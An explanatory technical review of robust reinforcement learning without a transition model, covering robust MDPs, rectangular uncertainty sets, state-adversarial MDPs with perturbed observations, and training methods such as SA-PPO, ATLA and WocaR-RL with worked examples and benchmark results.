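# Robust reinforcement learning without a transition model: perturbing observations, actions, policies, rewards and costs

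## Robust decision problems and what can be done without a transition model

Robust reinforcement learning looks for decision rules that still work when the environment differs from the one they were learned in. In reinforcement learning an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This procedure does not protect the agent against changes in its environment. Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a simulation rarely captures every physical aspect of the real system. A robot that has learned to walk in a simulator may therefore fall over on a real floor.

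The classical approach is to prepare for the worst case over a set of possible environments. This requires a description of the set or a simulator that can produce its members, and a learner often has neither. It can instead perturb what it has access to: its observations, actions, policy, rewards and costs, and the next states used in its calculations. Both approaches start from the same model of a decision problem.

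### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a,s') for each move from state s to state s' under action a, and a transition kernel P(s'|s,a). The kernel gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. Such a policy is stationary because it applies the same rule at every step. A history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has seen so far.

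The agent's aim is a high expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away has about a third of its face value. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from s onwards under a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. For an optimal policy the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

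V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) · ( r(s,a,s') + γV(s') )

and the sum runs over all next states s'. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, proves the facts that make this equation so useful. Its right-hand side is a contraction: insert two different guesses for V, and the largest gap between them shrinks at least by the factor γ. Repeated insertion, known as value iteration, therefore converges from any starting guess to the one solution. An agent that takes a maximising action in each state is then optimal from every starting state, and it gains nothing from randomising or from remembering the past.

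Two small problems illustrate the later comparisons. In the signal example, a fair coin determines at each step whether signal A or signal B appears. Action x matches A and action y matches B. The reward is 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch, and 0.6 for waiting, which is slightly more than the average reward for a blind guess. Because the agent's actions don't affect the next signal, it only needs to compare immediate rewards, and the optimal policy is to match every time, for a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, both signals have value 10. Waiting once and then acting optimally is worth 9.6, while a mismatch followed by optimal actions is worth 9.

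The two-route example ends after two moves, so it needs no discount. From the start, "short" leads to an edge and "long" to a field. At the edge, "forward" reaches a goal worth 10 and "sideways" leads to a fall worth −20. In the field, "forward" reaches a goal worth 8 and "sideways" leads to a stop worth 0. Working backwards gives the edge a value of 10 and the field a value of 8, so the short route is optimal. It is better by only 2, but a single wrong move lowers the return by 30 at the edge and by 8 in the field.

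### The worst case over a set of kernels

All of this presupposes the right kernel. In practice P is an estimate, and El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) warned that optimal solutions may be very sensitive to errors in it. A robust MDP therefore replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set U of kernels and judges each policy by its worst return:

max over π of min over P in U of J(π,P)

where J(π,P) is the expected return of policy π under kernel P. It is common to picture the minimum as the work of an adversary, who learns the agent's policy and then picks the kernel that hurts it most. The nominal environment, the one in which the agent trains or from which its data come, usually sits at the centre of U.

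This problem is hard for an arbitrary set U. Even its inner half, finding the worst return of one fixed policy, is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even an approximate solution is NP-hard to find. Ordinary MDPs, by contrast, can be solved in polynomial time with a linear program, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* notes.

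Computing the worst return can become hard when the adversary's choices in one state constrain its choices in others, as shown by a proof that Grand-Clément adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors. The proof uses a map of cities with one-way roads. The traveller makes no choices and earns 1 whenever he is in his home city, while the adversary sets the probability of each road. An extra condition ties the probabilities out of one city to those out of all the others, because the probabilities of the roads into any city must add up to 1, just as those of the roads out of it do. To keep the return low, the adversary delays each homecoming as long as possible, and the longest delay the condition permits is a tour through every city before the return home. Computing the worst return would therefore reveal whether the map has such a tour, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard problem.

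General sets can also make stationary policies suboptimal. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to the start. U contains just two kernels, one for each way of assigning the actions to the outcomes. The best stationary policy chooses between the actions with equal probability every time, for a worst-case return of about 2.37 when γ = 0.9. A policy with memory can choose at random once, see which action leads to the reward, and repeat that action from then on, for a return of about 4.29. Memory helps here because U is not convex. If the adversary may also mix the two kernels, it chooses the even mixture, under which past outcomes carry no information and memory does not help.

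### Rectangular sets

The usual way out is a restriction on U. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results for ordinary problems carry over when the set has a property he called rectangularity. A set is sa-rectangular when it is a product of separate sets U(s,a), one for each state-action pair, so that the choice of a distribution for one pair leaves the choices for all other pairs open. The worst case then splits into small pieces, and the robust Bellman equation holds:

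V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s') · ( r(s,a,s') + γV(s') )

It differs from the ordinary equation only by the inner minimum over distributions p of the next state. The right-hand side is still a contraction with factor γ, so value iteration converges, and if the sets are closed, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, extensively in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It lets the adversary choose independently in each state, but its choices for the actions within a state may be linked. If the set is also convex, which rules out gaps of the kind just described, a stationary policy remains optimal, though it may have to randomise. Grand-Clément constructs a case with two states and two actions in which the optimal policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73. Randomising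 helps because the adversary cannot make both actions bad at once.

According to Grand-Clément, the product structure matters so much because policies already have it. An agent can choose its action in each state independently of its choices in other states, which lets the Bellman equation treat states one at a time. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose independently in each state too. Finding the worst kernel against a fixed policy then becomes an ordinary MDP, with the adversary as the agent and the distributions in U as its actions. The inner minimum must still be computed at every step, and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this can take too much computation to be practical.

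Rectangular uncertainty sets can also be unrealistic. If one unknown quantity, such as the friction of a floor, affects every state, then the true kernels vary together. A rectangular adversary can still make the floor slippery under the left foot and sticky under the right, so the agent prepares for conditions that cannot occur. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give the smallest example, in which two states always share the same unknown distribution w. The smallest s-rectangular set containing that family includes every pair (w₁, w₂), even those where w₁ and w₂ differ. They propose instead that a few underlying factors generate all the transition probabilities and that the adversary choose each factor independently. In their two numerical examples, the resulting policy did better than the s-rectangular one in both the worst case and the nominal environment.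 However, *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) concludes that only s-rectangular models are tractable in all generality, although many others are tractable in a weaker sense.

### Measuring how far two distributions lie apart

Most uncertainty sets contain every transition kernel within some radius of the nominal one, so which kernels they include depends on how distance is measured. Three measures recur, both for distributions over next states and for a policy's distributions over actions.

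- Total variation distance is half the sum of absolute differences, TV(p,q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|. It equals the share of probability that one must move to turn p into q.
- KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the expected log-ratio, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln( p(i)/q(i) ). It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that q rules out.
- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which probability must travel to turn p into q. It presupposes a distance between the outcomes themselves.

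The total variation distance between a coin with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and a fair coin is 0.3, while the KL divergence is 0.19 or 0.22, depending on the direction. The measures differ more when outcomes have positions. Suppose a robot's foot lands exactly on a mark under the nominal kernel, a centimetre past it under one alternative, and a metre past it under another. Both alternatives are at total variation distance 1 from the nominal kernel, the maximum, and both have infinite KL divergence from it. Only the Wasserstein distance differs between them, at 0.01 metres for the first and 1 metre for the second.

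The choice of measure thus determines what the adversary can do. Within a total variation radius, it can move a small share of probability to any state, including the worst, and reduce the expected value by up to that share times the gap between the best and worst state values. The contamination set is similar, with kernels that follow the nominal one with probability 1−R and any distribution over states with probability R. A bound on KL(p‖q), where q is the nominal distribution, restricts the adversary to next states that were already possible. A Wasserstein bound allows new next states, but the farther the adversary moves probability, the less of it it can move.

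### Four kinds of access

The minimum in the robust Bellman equation is taken over distributions of the next state, so computing it requires some access to those distributions. If the model is known, the trainer has an explicit kernel and an explicit uncertainty set around it, and value iteration only takes computing time. A controllable simulator gives no formula for the kernel, but it lets the trainer change the physics, such as mass, friction or external forces. Each setting defines a different kernel, from which the trainer can draw as many samples as the budget allows. Some of the methods that Moos and colleagues survey use this kind of access to train an adversary that pushes the simulated robot.

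An agent that interacts with one fixed environment is worse off, because it only receives next states from the nominal kernel. However much experience it collects, it cannot observe what would have happened to a heavier robot. A trainer with only a log of past transitions cannot choose the actions either.

A record of observed transitions can still support a robust MDP if the problem is small. One can admit every kernel whose probabilities lie within some margin of the observed frequencies, as Grand-Clément describes, and use a narrower margin for transitions observed many times. An earlier version of *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) uses an observation history to derive a region that contains the true parameters with probability 1−β. The policy with the best worst-case return over that region achieves at least that return with confidence 1−β. But estimating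 frequencies requires repeated visits to the same state, and when the state is a list of joint angles and velocities, hardly any state recurs exactly. Counting then does not help without further assumptions about how the kernel varies across states.

"Model-free" and "simulator-free" mean different things. A model-free learner never estimates the transition kernel. Q-learning is the standard example. After a transition from s to s' under action a with reward r, it moves its estimate of Q(s,a) a little towards r + γ · max over a' of Q(s',a'). This rule doesn't need the kernel because, over many visits, the observed next states supply the average in the Bellman equation. A method is simulator-free if the trainer is not allowed to change the physics. A model-free learner trained on twenty different friction settings is therefore not simulator-free, while a planner that fits a kernel to logged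 data is simulator-free but not model-free.

The distinction explains why robustness is harder to learn than ordinary control. Experience in the nominal environment is enough to estimate averages over the nominal kernel, but it contains no samples from the worse kernels over which the minimum is taken. Methods that perturb observations, actions or policies try to substitute for those samples with changes on the learner's side. Most experiments with these methods run in MuJoCo, a physics engine for simulated robots, and leave its physics unchanged during training. The simulator stands in for a real machine, on which trial and error is expensive. Experimenters may later alter mass or friction to test the finished policy, but the learner gets no training data from these altered environments.

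### Where each perturbation enters

At each step of the interaction between agent and environment, the agent receives an observation of the true state s. An observation perturbation changes this observation but not s. For example, a robot's sensors may indicate that it is leaning when it is upright. The policy then converts the observation into action probabilities. A policy perturbation changes either these probabilities or the parameters that produce them, which are typically the weights of a neural network.

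Next the agent draws an action and sends it to the environment. Two perturbations can change the action on the way. Action replacement substitutes another action with a fixed probability. Action disturbance adds a bounded quantity to the action at every step, so it requires continuous actions such as motor torques. The environment then responds according to its transition kernel. The classical robust MDP and training with external forces perturb this kernel. The other perturbations leave it unchanged, although some have the same effect as changing it. For example, replacing "forward" with "sideways" one time in ten has the same effect as a kernel under which "forward" moves the agent sideways one time in ten.

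The environment returns a reward along with the next state s'. In problems with safety constraints, it also returns a cost, a second number whose expected total must stay below a limit. The trainer can perturb the reward or the cost before the agent uses it. Finally, the agent updates its value estimate from the transition it has just made. A next-state perturbation replaces s' in that update with a less favourable state, but the agent continues from the real s'.

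Moos and colleagues sort robust methods into four groups according to whether they alter transitions, external forces, actions or observations, and note that the first two concern the environment and the last two the agent's decision. Perturbing an observation or action during training leads the agent to visit states it would otherwise have missed, so it gains real experience of them. Perturbing the reward, cost or next state used in a value update changes only the calculation, and affects the agent's behaviour later, through the resulting policy. In every case a perturbation budget limits the adversary. The budget may be a radius around the true observation, a probability of replacement, or the weight with which a disturbance enters the action.

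## Perturbed observations: the decision problem and its limits

A policy acts on the agent's observations, which can be wrong. A car's GPS position may be off by a few metres, and a route that is safe for that position may take the car into a wall. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP, to study the worst errors of this kind. It adds to an ordinary MDP a perturbation set B(s) for each state s, which contains the states that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. For a robot, B(s) is usually a small box around the true sensor readings, and its half-width ε is the perturbation budget.

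At each step the adversary observes the true state s and picks an observation ŝ from B(s). The agent sees only ŝ and draws an action a from π(·|ŝ). The environment then moves to s' with probability P(s'|s,a) and gives the reward r(s,a,s'). The transition and the reward both depend on the true s, so the adversary can hurt the agent only by inducing it to take a worse action.

In the signal example, suppose the adversary can show either signal regardless of the coin toss, so B(A) = B(B) = {A, B}. If the agent follows the matching policy, the adversary shows the opposite signal every time, and the reward falls from 1 per step to 0. An agent that ignores the signal and flips its own coin to choose between x and y earns 0.5 on average, whatever the adversary does. Waiting earns 0.6. No policy can guarantee a higher average, because the adversary can show A at every step. The observation then carries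 no information about the coin, so choosing x or y is a guess. Remembering earlier observations doesn't help, since the tosses are independent. With γ = 0.9, the adversary lowers the best achievable value from 10 to 6.

### Two neighbouring models

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent also receives an observation instead of the state, but each state produces its observations with fixed probabilities. A faulty display that always swaps A and B fits this model. An agent that discovers the fault can reverse its rule and earn 1 per step again. The adversary in an SA-MDP would respond to the reversed rule by showing the true signals, and the reward would drop back to 0. Because the observations depend on the policy, no fixed table of probabilities can describe them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*,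 prove that the agent's problem becomes a POMDP once the adversary's rule is fixed. Solving the full SA-MDP requires one policy that performs well against a whole set of such rules.

In a robust MDP, by contrast, the adversary changes the kernel and the agent sees the true state. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares this max-min problem, which takes the minimum over kernels and rewards, with the perturbed-observation problem, which takes it over observed states. If the coin in the signal example gave A nine times in ten, matching would still earn 1 per step, because the agent would see every signal correctly. An agent that waits for fear of false signals would earn 0.4 less per step with no benefit. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the robust MDP the better model for changes in physical parameters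 such as mass and length.

### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

As long as the policy stays fixed, finding its worst adversary is an ordinary MDP. The agent becomes part of the adversary's environment. The adversary's actions are the observations in B(s), its reward is the negative of the agent's, and showing ŝ in state s leads to s' with probability

P_π(s'|s,ŝ) = Σ π(a|ŝ) · P(s'|s,a)

where the sum runs over actions. A worst adversary therefore exists, and against a policy without memory it needs neither randomness nor memory of its own. The value of the policy under this adversary satisfies

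V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a|ŝ) · Σ P(s'|s,a) · ( r(s,a,s') + γV(s') )

with the outer sum over actions and the inner one over next states. The false state ŝ enters only through the policy.

The right-hand side is a contraction, by nearly the same argument as for an ordinary MDP. Suppose two guesses, V and W, are inserted, and V gives the larger result at some state. Let ŝ be the observation that attains the minimum for W. The minimum for V is no larger than what V gives at ŝ, so the two results differ by at most their difference at ŝ. The rewards cancel in that difference, leaving γ times an average of V(s') − W(s'), which is at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses. Repeated insertion therefore converges to the policy's worst-case value.

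This argument fails when the agent also optimises. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, analyse a natural scheme that derives a cautious policy from the current action values, finds the adversary's best response, and updates the values under that pair. The update is a contraction for any fixed policy, but the policy changes with the values, so the sequence may not converge.

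### The set of environments implied by false observations

A perturbed observation ŝ in B(s) affects the environment only by making the agent act in s with the probabilities π(·|ŝ). The worst case for a given policy is therefore a worst case over the kernels P_π(·|s,ŝ), with the rewards adjusted to match. Evaluating the policy is easy because the adversary picks ŝ separately in each state, so its choices are as independent as in a rectangular set.

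This set differs from the uncertainty set of a robust MDP in two ways. First, it contains only outcomes that the agent's own actions could produce in the nominal environment. For example, a false observation cannot make the robot slide if no action can. Second, it depends on the policy. In a robust MDP, the agent faces the same U whatever it does. Here, the agent can shrink the set by making its action probabilities vary less across B(s). If they do not vary at all, the set contains a single kernel and the policy is immune to false observations, as waiting is in the signal example.

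A policy that is immune to perturbations can still perform poorly. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player takes a chicken across a busy road, Sun and Zheng tested an agent trained for large perturbations with an earlier robust method. It had learned to move forward whatever it saw, and it scored about 21. An ordinary agent scored 34 with true observations and 0 under attack.

The agent's problem also becomes harder, because it can no longer choose its action in each state separately. The probabilities π(·|ŝ) apply in every true state from which the adversary can show ŝ. The adversary can still choose what to show in each state separately.

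### No policy need be best in every state

Zhang and colleagues show the consequence in an example with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving in state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time. With true observations, the agent moves out of state 1 and stays in state 2 or 3, which gives a value of 100 from every starting state. The table lists worst-case values under the adversary. The first four rows follow the paper, and the last is an additional calculation for the same example.

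| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal with true observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

If a deterministic policy stays on one observation and moves on another, the adversary can choose the agent's action. The adversary induces the wrong action in every state, and the agent earns nothing. Six of the eight deterministic policies fail in this way. The other two ignore the observation, and each does worse than the coin flip from at least one of the three states. Deterministic policies suffice in an ordinary MDP, but here they can do worse than a stochastic policy.

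Even if random policies are allowed, no stationary policy is best in every state. A policy that was best in every state would have to be worth 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always stay" is. It would then have to stay with certainty on every observation that the adversary can show there, including "state 1". But an agent that stays on every observation also stays in state 1 forever and earns 0 from there, which is less than the coin flip earns.

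The last row of the table shows the trade-off. The adversary may show the same state forever, so a stationary policy can guarantee no more than it would earn by always using its action probabilities for that state. It is therefore enough to compare policies that ignore the observation, which differ only in their probability of staying. From state 1, a probability of about 0.9 is best and guarantees about 61. From states 2 and 3, staying more often is better, and always staying is best. Which policy to prefer therefore depends on where the agent is likely to start. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves the same non-existence result for problems with several agents.

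### When the conflict disappears

The trade-off arises only if two states with different best actions can produce the same observation. If the sets B(s) do not overlap, each observation, even a false one, identifies the true state, so a policy can still choose the best action in every state. Overlap is also harmless if the states involved share the same best action. In the two-route example, "forward" is the best action at both the edge and the field, so an adversary that confuses them cannot hurt the optimal policy, which still earns 10.

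Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, use this observation to respond to the non-existence result. They assume that every state in B(s) has the same optimal actions as s. The ordinary optimal policy is then also the best policy under the worst adversary, from every state, so robustness does not reduce ordinary performance. They argue that exceptions are rare because, apart from unusual discontinuities, a state can violate the assumption only if it lies within about ε of a state where actions tie for best. They estimate that such states have volume on the order of ε^d, where d is the number of state dimensions.

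That estimate applies when ties occur at isolated points. More often, ties form a surface, such as the boundary between states where a car should brake and states where it should accelerate, and the band around a surface has a volume proportional to ε itself. The agent may also visit a small region often. For example, a controller that balances a pole keeps it near upright, where the best push switches from left to right.

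Tiny perturbations defeat many trained agents, even though the optimal policy is often robust. Li and colleagues trace this to how the networks approximate action values. They construct a problem in which an estimate with an arbitrarily small average error still leaves a harmful observation near almost every state. A small maximum error prevents this. But even an exact optimal policy can be vulnerable. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed one without a neural network, for a small grid with a goal and several traps. An adversary that could only report one of the four neighbouring cells repeatedly drove the agent into a trap.

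### A bound on the lost value

Even without a best policy to aim for, one can limit how much a given policy loses. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every policy π

max over s of ( V(s) − V_adv(s) ) ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

where V is the value with true observations, V_adv the value under the worst adversary, and

α = 2 · ( 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ) · max |r|.

The constant α does not depend on the policy, so the trainer can improve the guarantee only by making the action probabilities at s and at its possible observations more alike. The main training methods for this problem add a regulariser that does this. An agent that ignores its observations has distance 0 and loses no return to perturbation, but its return may be low even without perturbation.

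When the discount factor is near 1, the bound is usually too loose to be informative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the constant is 182 and no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when the total variation distance is below about 0.055. With the same rewards and γ = 0.99, the constant is 19,802 and the largest possible loss is 100, which lowers the threshold to about 0.005. In the three-state example, the ordinary optimal policy has a total variation distance of 1 and loses 100, while the bound is 19,802.

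The rapid growth of α nevertheless partly reflects how much value a policy can really lose. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes the right action, and nothing after its first mistake. Its policy makes no mistakes on true observations and errs with probability 0.001 per step on false ones. With γ = 0.99, false observations reduce its value from 100 to about 90.9, a loss of 9.1 where the bound allows 19.8. Small changes in the action probabilities can thus cause large losses, because the agent risks a mistake at every step and a mistake affects all later rewards. The bound becomes very loose only at larger distances, where it keeps growing linearly although the loss cannot.

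### Memory

All the policies so far react only to the current observation. In the three-state example, memory can help a lot. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can move once and then stay forever. This earns 100 without using any observations, while the best stationary policy guarantees about 61.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory always restores a best policy. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that it does not, using the same three states. A policy that is best from every start must guarantee 100 from state 3 and more than 0 from state 1. Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and the adversary reports the true state. To earn anything, the agent must at some step give "move" a positive probability, and until then its record shows only state 1 and the action "stay". An adversary can forge this record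 when the agent really starts in state 3. The agent then moves with positive probability where it should have stayed, and its value falls below 100.

Fixing the distribution over starting states removes the difficulty. Kaplowitz and colleagues show that a best policy then exists if the agent and the adversary can both use everything they have seen. The best policies are exactly those in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. They also give an algorithm that computes such a pair to any desired accuracy, but it is practical only for short problems, because adding two steps multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30 in their tests.

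Memory also helps the adversary, so the agent may end up worse off when both have it. Kaplowitz and colleagues construct a two-step game that is worth 0.25 to the agent when neither side has memory and 0 when both do, because the adversary can then base its false report on the agent's first action. In a version of Freeway with twelve decisions and two easily confused starting screens, memory on both sides instead raised the agent's value from about 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.86 without an adversary. They had to add the uncertainty about the start because, in the default game, the agent could ignore the screen and follow an optimal fixed sequence of moves.

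Memory is most effective against an adversary that cannot adapt. For the small grid with traps, Zhang and colleagues used a POMDP solver to compute a controller with eight memory states, and it almost eliminated the effect of the false reports. But the solver was given the adversary's rule, and the result does not extend to an adversary that knows the controller and changes its reports in response.

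### Beliefs about the true state

An agent does not need to store its whole history if it can summarise what the history implies about the true state. In a POMDP, a probability distribution over states, updated by Bayes' rule, is a sufficient summary. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) applies this idea to perturbed observations. However, Bayes' rule requires the probability of each observation in each state, which here depends on an adversary whose strategy the agent does not know.

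Sun and Zheng avoid the problem by tracking a set of possible states instead of a distribution. Their perturbation sets are balls of radius ε, so the true state always lies in the ball around the observation. The first belief set M₀ is the ball around the first observation. After each action a_t the agent collects every state it could have reached from M_t, and keeps those compatible with the new observation:

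M_{t+1} = { s' : P(s'|s,a_t) > 0 for some s in M_t } ∩ B(ŝ_{t+1})

The agent takes the action whose lowest estimated value over the set of possible states is highest. Suppose a robot in a corridor has a position sensor that can be wrong by up to two cells. If the sensor first reads 10, the robot is somewhere in cells 8 to 12. The robot moves one cell to the right, so it must now be in cells 9 to 13. A new reading of 13 allows cells 11 to 15, so only 11, 12 and 13 remain possible. Without memory, the agent would have to guard against all five cells from 11 to 15 instead of these three.

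The update requires knowing which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, so the method uses part of the transition model. For large problems, Sun and Zheng replace the exact set with candidate states from a recurrent neural network, which they train beforehand on trajectories with random actions and random perturbations. In a continuous grid world with strong perturbations, combining the belief with worst-case choice gave an average return of 176 over ten episodes. The belief alone averaged 46 and worst-case choice alone −71, both with a wide spread between episodes. How much a belief set helps depends on how far the agent's history narrows down the current state. In the signal example, both signals are possible after every toss, so the set never shrinks, and waiting remains the best the agent can do on average.

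## Training policies to withstand perturbed observations

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues turned their bound on the lost value into a training method. They took three standard algorithms and added a regulariser that keeps the action probabilities similar across B(s). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves a stochastic policy in small steps, each based on fresh experience. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns a policy that outputs a single continuous action in each state. A deep Q-network (DQN) performs Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The robust versions have the prefix SA, for "state-adversarial".

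### Penalising sensitivity to the observation

Total variation distance is awkward to compute for most continuous distributions, so SA-PPO penalises the KL divergence, which limits it through TV ≤ √(KL/2). For continuous actions PPO usually draws from a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ(s) is the output of a neural network. If the covariance matrix Σ is the same in every state, then

KL = ½ · (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

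For a single motor torque, the KL divergence is the squared shift of the mean divided by twice the variance. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and a false observation shifts the mean by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.02. This limits the total variation distance to at most 0.1, and the actual distance is about 0.08.

At each visited state s, SA-PPO takes the maximum of this quantity over all observations ŝ in B(s). It sums these maxima, multiplies the sum by a weight κ and adds the result to the training loss. Each update therefore searches for the observation that changes the action most, then adjusts the network to reduce that change.

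A gradient search that starts from the true state s never moves, because the KL divergence has its minimum of 0 at ŝ = s and its gradient there is zero. One remedy adds random noise to the search steps, which finds a harmful observation, though perhaps not the worst. The other, convex relaxation, replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with linear upper and lower bounds. This gives an upper bound on the divergence over all of B(s), which training then reduces. Computing the bound takes a constant factor longer than evaluating the network. Neither remedy needs extra steps in the environment, because the penalty depends only on the visited states and the policy network.

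The other two algorithms need different penalties. Under DDPG, two different actions are at total variation distance 1 however close they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine a little Gaussian noise on each action, which makes the distance grow with the gap between the actions, and penalise the largest gap. For DQN, only a change in the highest-valued action a* matters. The penalty in state s is

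max( max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*) ], −c )

with a small positive margin c. It stops falling once a* leads every other action by at least c at every possible observation.

The 2020 experiments used simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, each normalised sensor reading could be wrong by up to 0.075. Ordinary PPO had an average return of 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. SA-PPO with convex relaxation raised these averages to 3,704 and 1,224. The gain was much larger for Humanoid, whose state has 376 dimensions. The noisy search raised its return under attack from 884 to 6,074 and its return without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624.

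### Why training on perturbed inputs often failed

A simpler idea is to attack the agent during training. In the same Hopper experiment, an agent attacked on half of its training steps scored an average of only 174 without an attack and 42 with one.

The training attack was part of the problem. PPO learns state values but not action values, so the attack searched for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). But V(ŝ) is the value of being in ŝ, while the damage depends on what happens when the agent is in s but takes the action it would choose in ŝ. In the two-route example, the field has a lower value than the edge, so this attack would show "field" to an agent at the edge. The agent would go forward, which is the right action at the edge, and lose nothing.

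Reinforcement learning also lacks the fixed labels that make such training work for image classifiers. A distorted picture of a cat still has the label "cat", but an agent has to discover good actions from its own experience, which the attack makes worse. The damage is not always as severe as in the 2020 test. When Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of training for their 2021 paper, the Hopper agent averaged 2,755 without an attack, but it fell to 291 under the strongest attack, below the 636 of ordinary PPO.

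### Alternating training with a learned adversary

A smoothness penalty treats all changes in the action alike, although some mistakes reduce the return far more than others. Suppose that in the two-route example false observations make the agent move sideways with probability q in every position. The short route is then worth 10 − 30q and the long one 8 − 8q, so the long route is better once q exceeds 1/11. The penalty can reduce q, but if q is still 0.2, the agent should also switch to the long route. It learns to do so only if its training takes into account how much the mistakes reduce the return.

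Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the method of the 2021 paper, supplies this information. It relies on the fact that the worst adversary for a fixed policy solves an ordinary MDP. The training loop has two halves:

1. The adversary's network stays fixed while the agent acts on false observations and updates its policy from the rewards.
2. The agent's network stays fixed while the adversary observes the true state, proposes a change to the observation, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. A projection keeps each false observation inside B(s).

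The agent and the adversary both learn with PPO. The adversary needs no access to the inside of the agent's network, because the agent is part of the adversary's environment. The agent must learn from the false observations, as Zhang and colleagues found that training it on the true states gave worse results. They also gave some agents a recurrent network, which can carry forward information from earlier observations.

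ATLA needs more experience than ordinary PPO because it collects separate samples to train the agent and the adversary. On three tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps and ordinary PPO for 2 million.

The clearest result came from HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, with a radius of 0.15. Each attacked return is the lowest across six kinds of attack, and each row describes the agent with median robustness among 21 training runs.

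| Agent | Return without attack | Return under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 | −660 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with recurrent network | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with recurrent network and smoothness penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 |

The two approaches complement each other. In Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 state dimensions, the return under attack was 716 for ATLA with a recurrent network, 2,511 for SA-PPO, and 3,765 for the combination. In Hopper, no value of the penalty weight κ made SA-PPO as robust as the best ATLA agents, and raising κ to 1 lowered the return without an attack to 1,436.

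### Worst-case values without a second learner

The adversary's experience is expensive, and WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids it. As Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, describe it, the method learns a second action-value function for the worst case and mixes it with the ordinary one when it improves the policy. For a deterministic policy, the worst-case values satisfy

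Q_w(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) · ( r(s,a,s') + γ · min over a' in A(s') of Q_w(s',a') )

where A(s') contains every action that some observation in B(s') could induce. The next states follow the nominal kernel, so ordinary transitions are enough to learn Q_w. Convex relaxation of the policy network supplies a set that is certain to include all of A(s'). If the set is too large, the minimum can only become lower. An exact solution would therefore be a lower limit on the return under any adversary within the radius, over the agent's whole future. In practice a neural network approximates Q_w, and its estimate carries no such guarantee.

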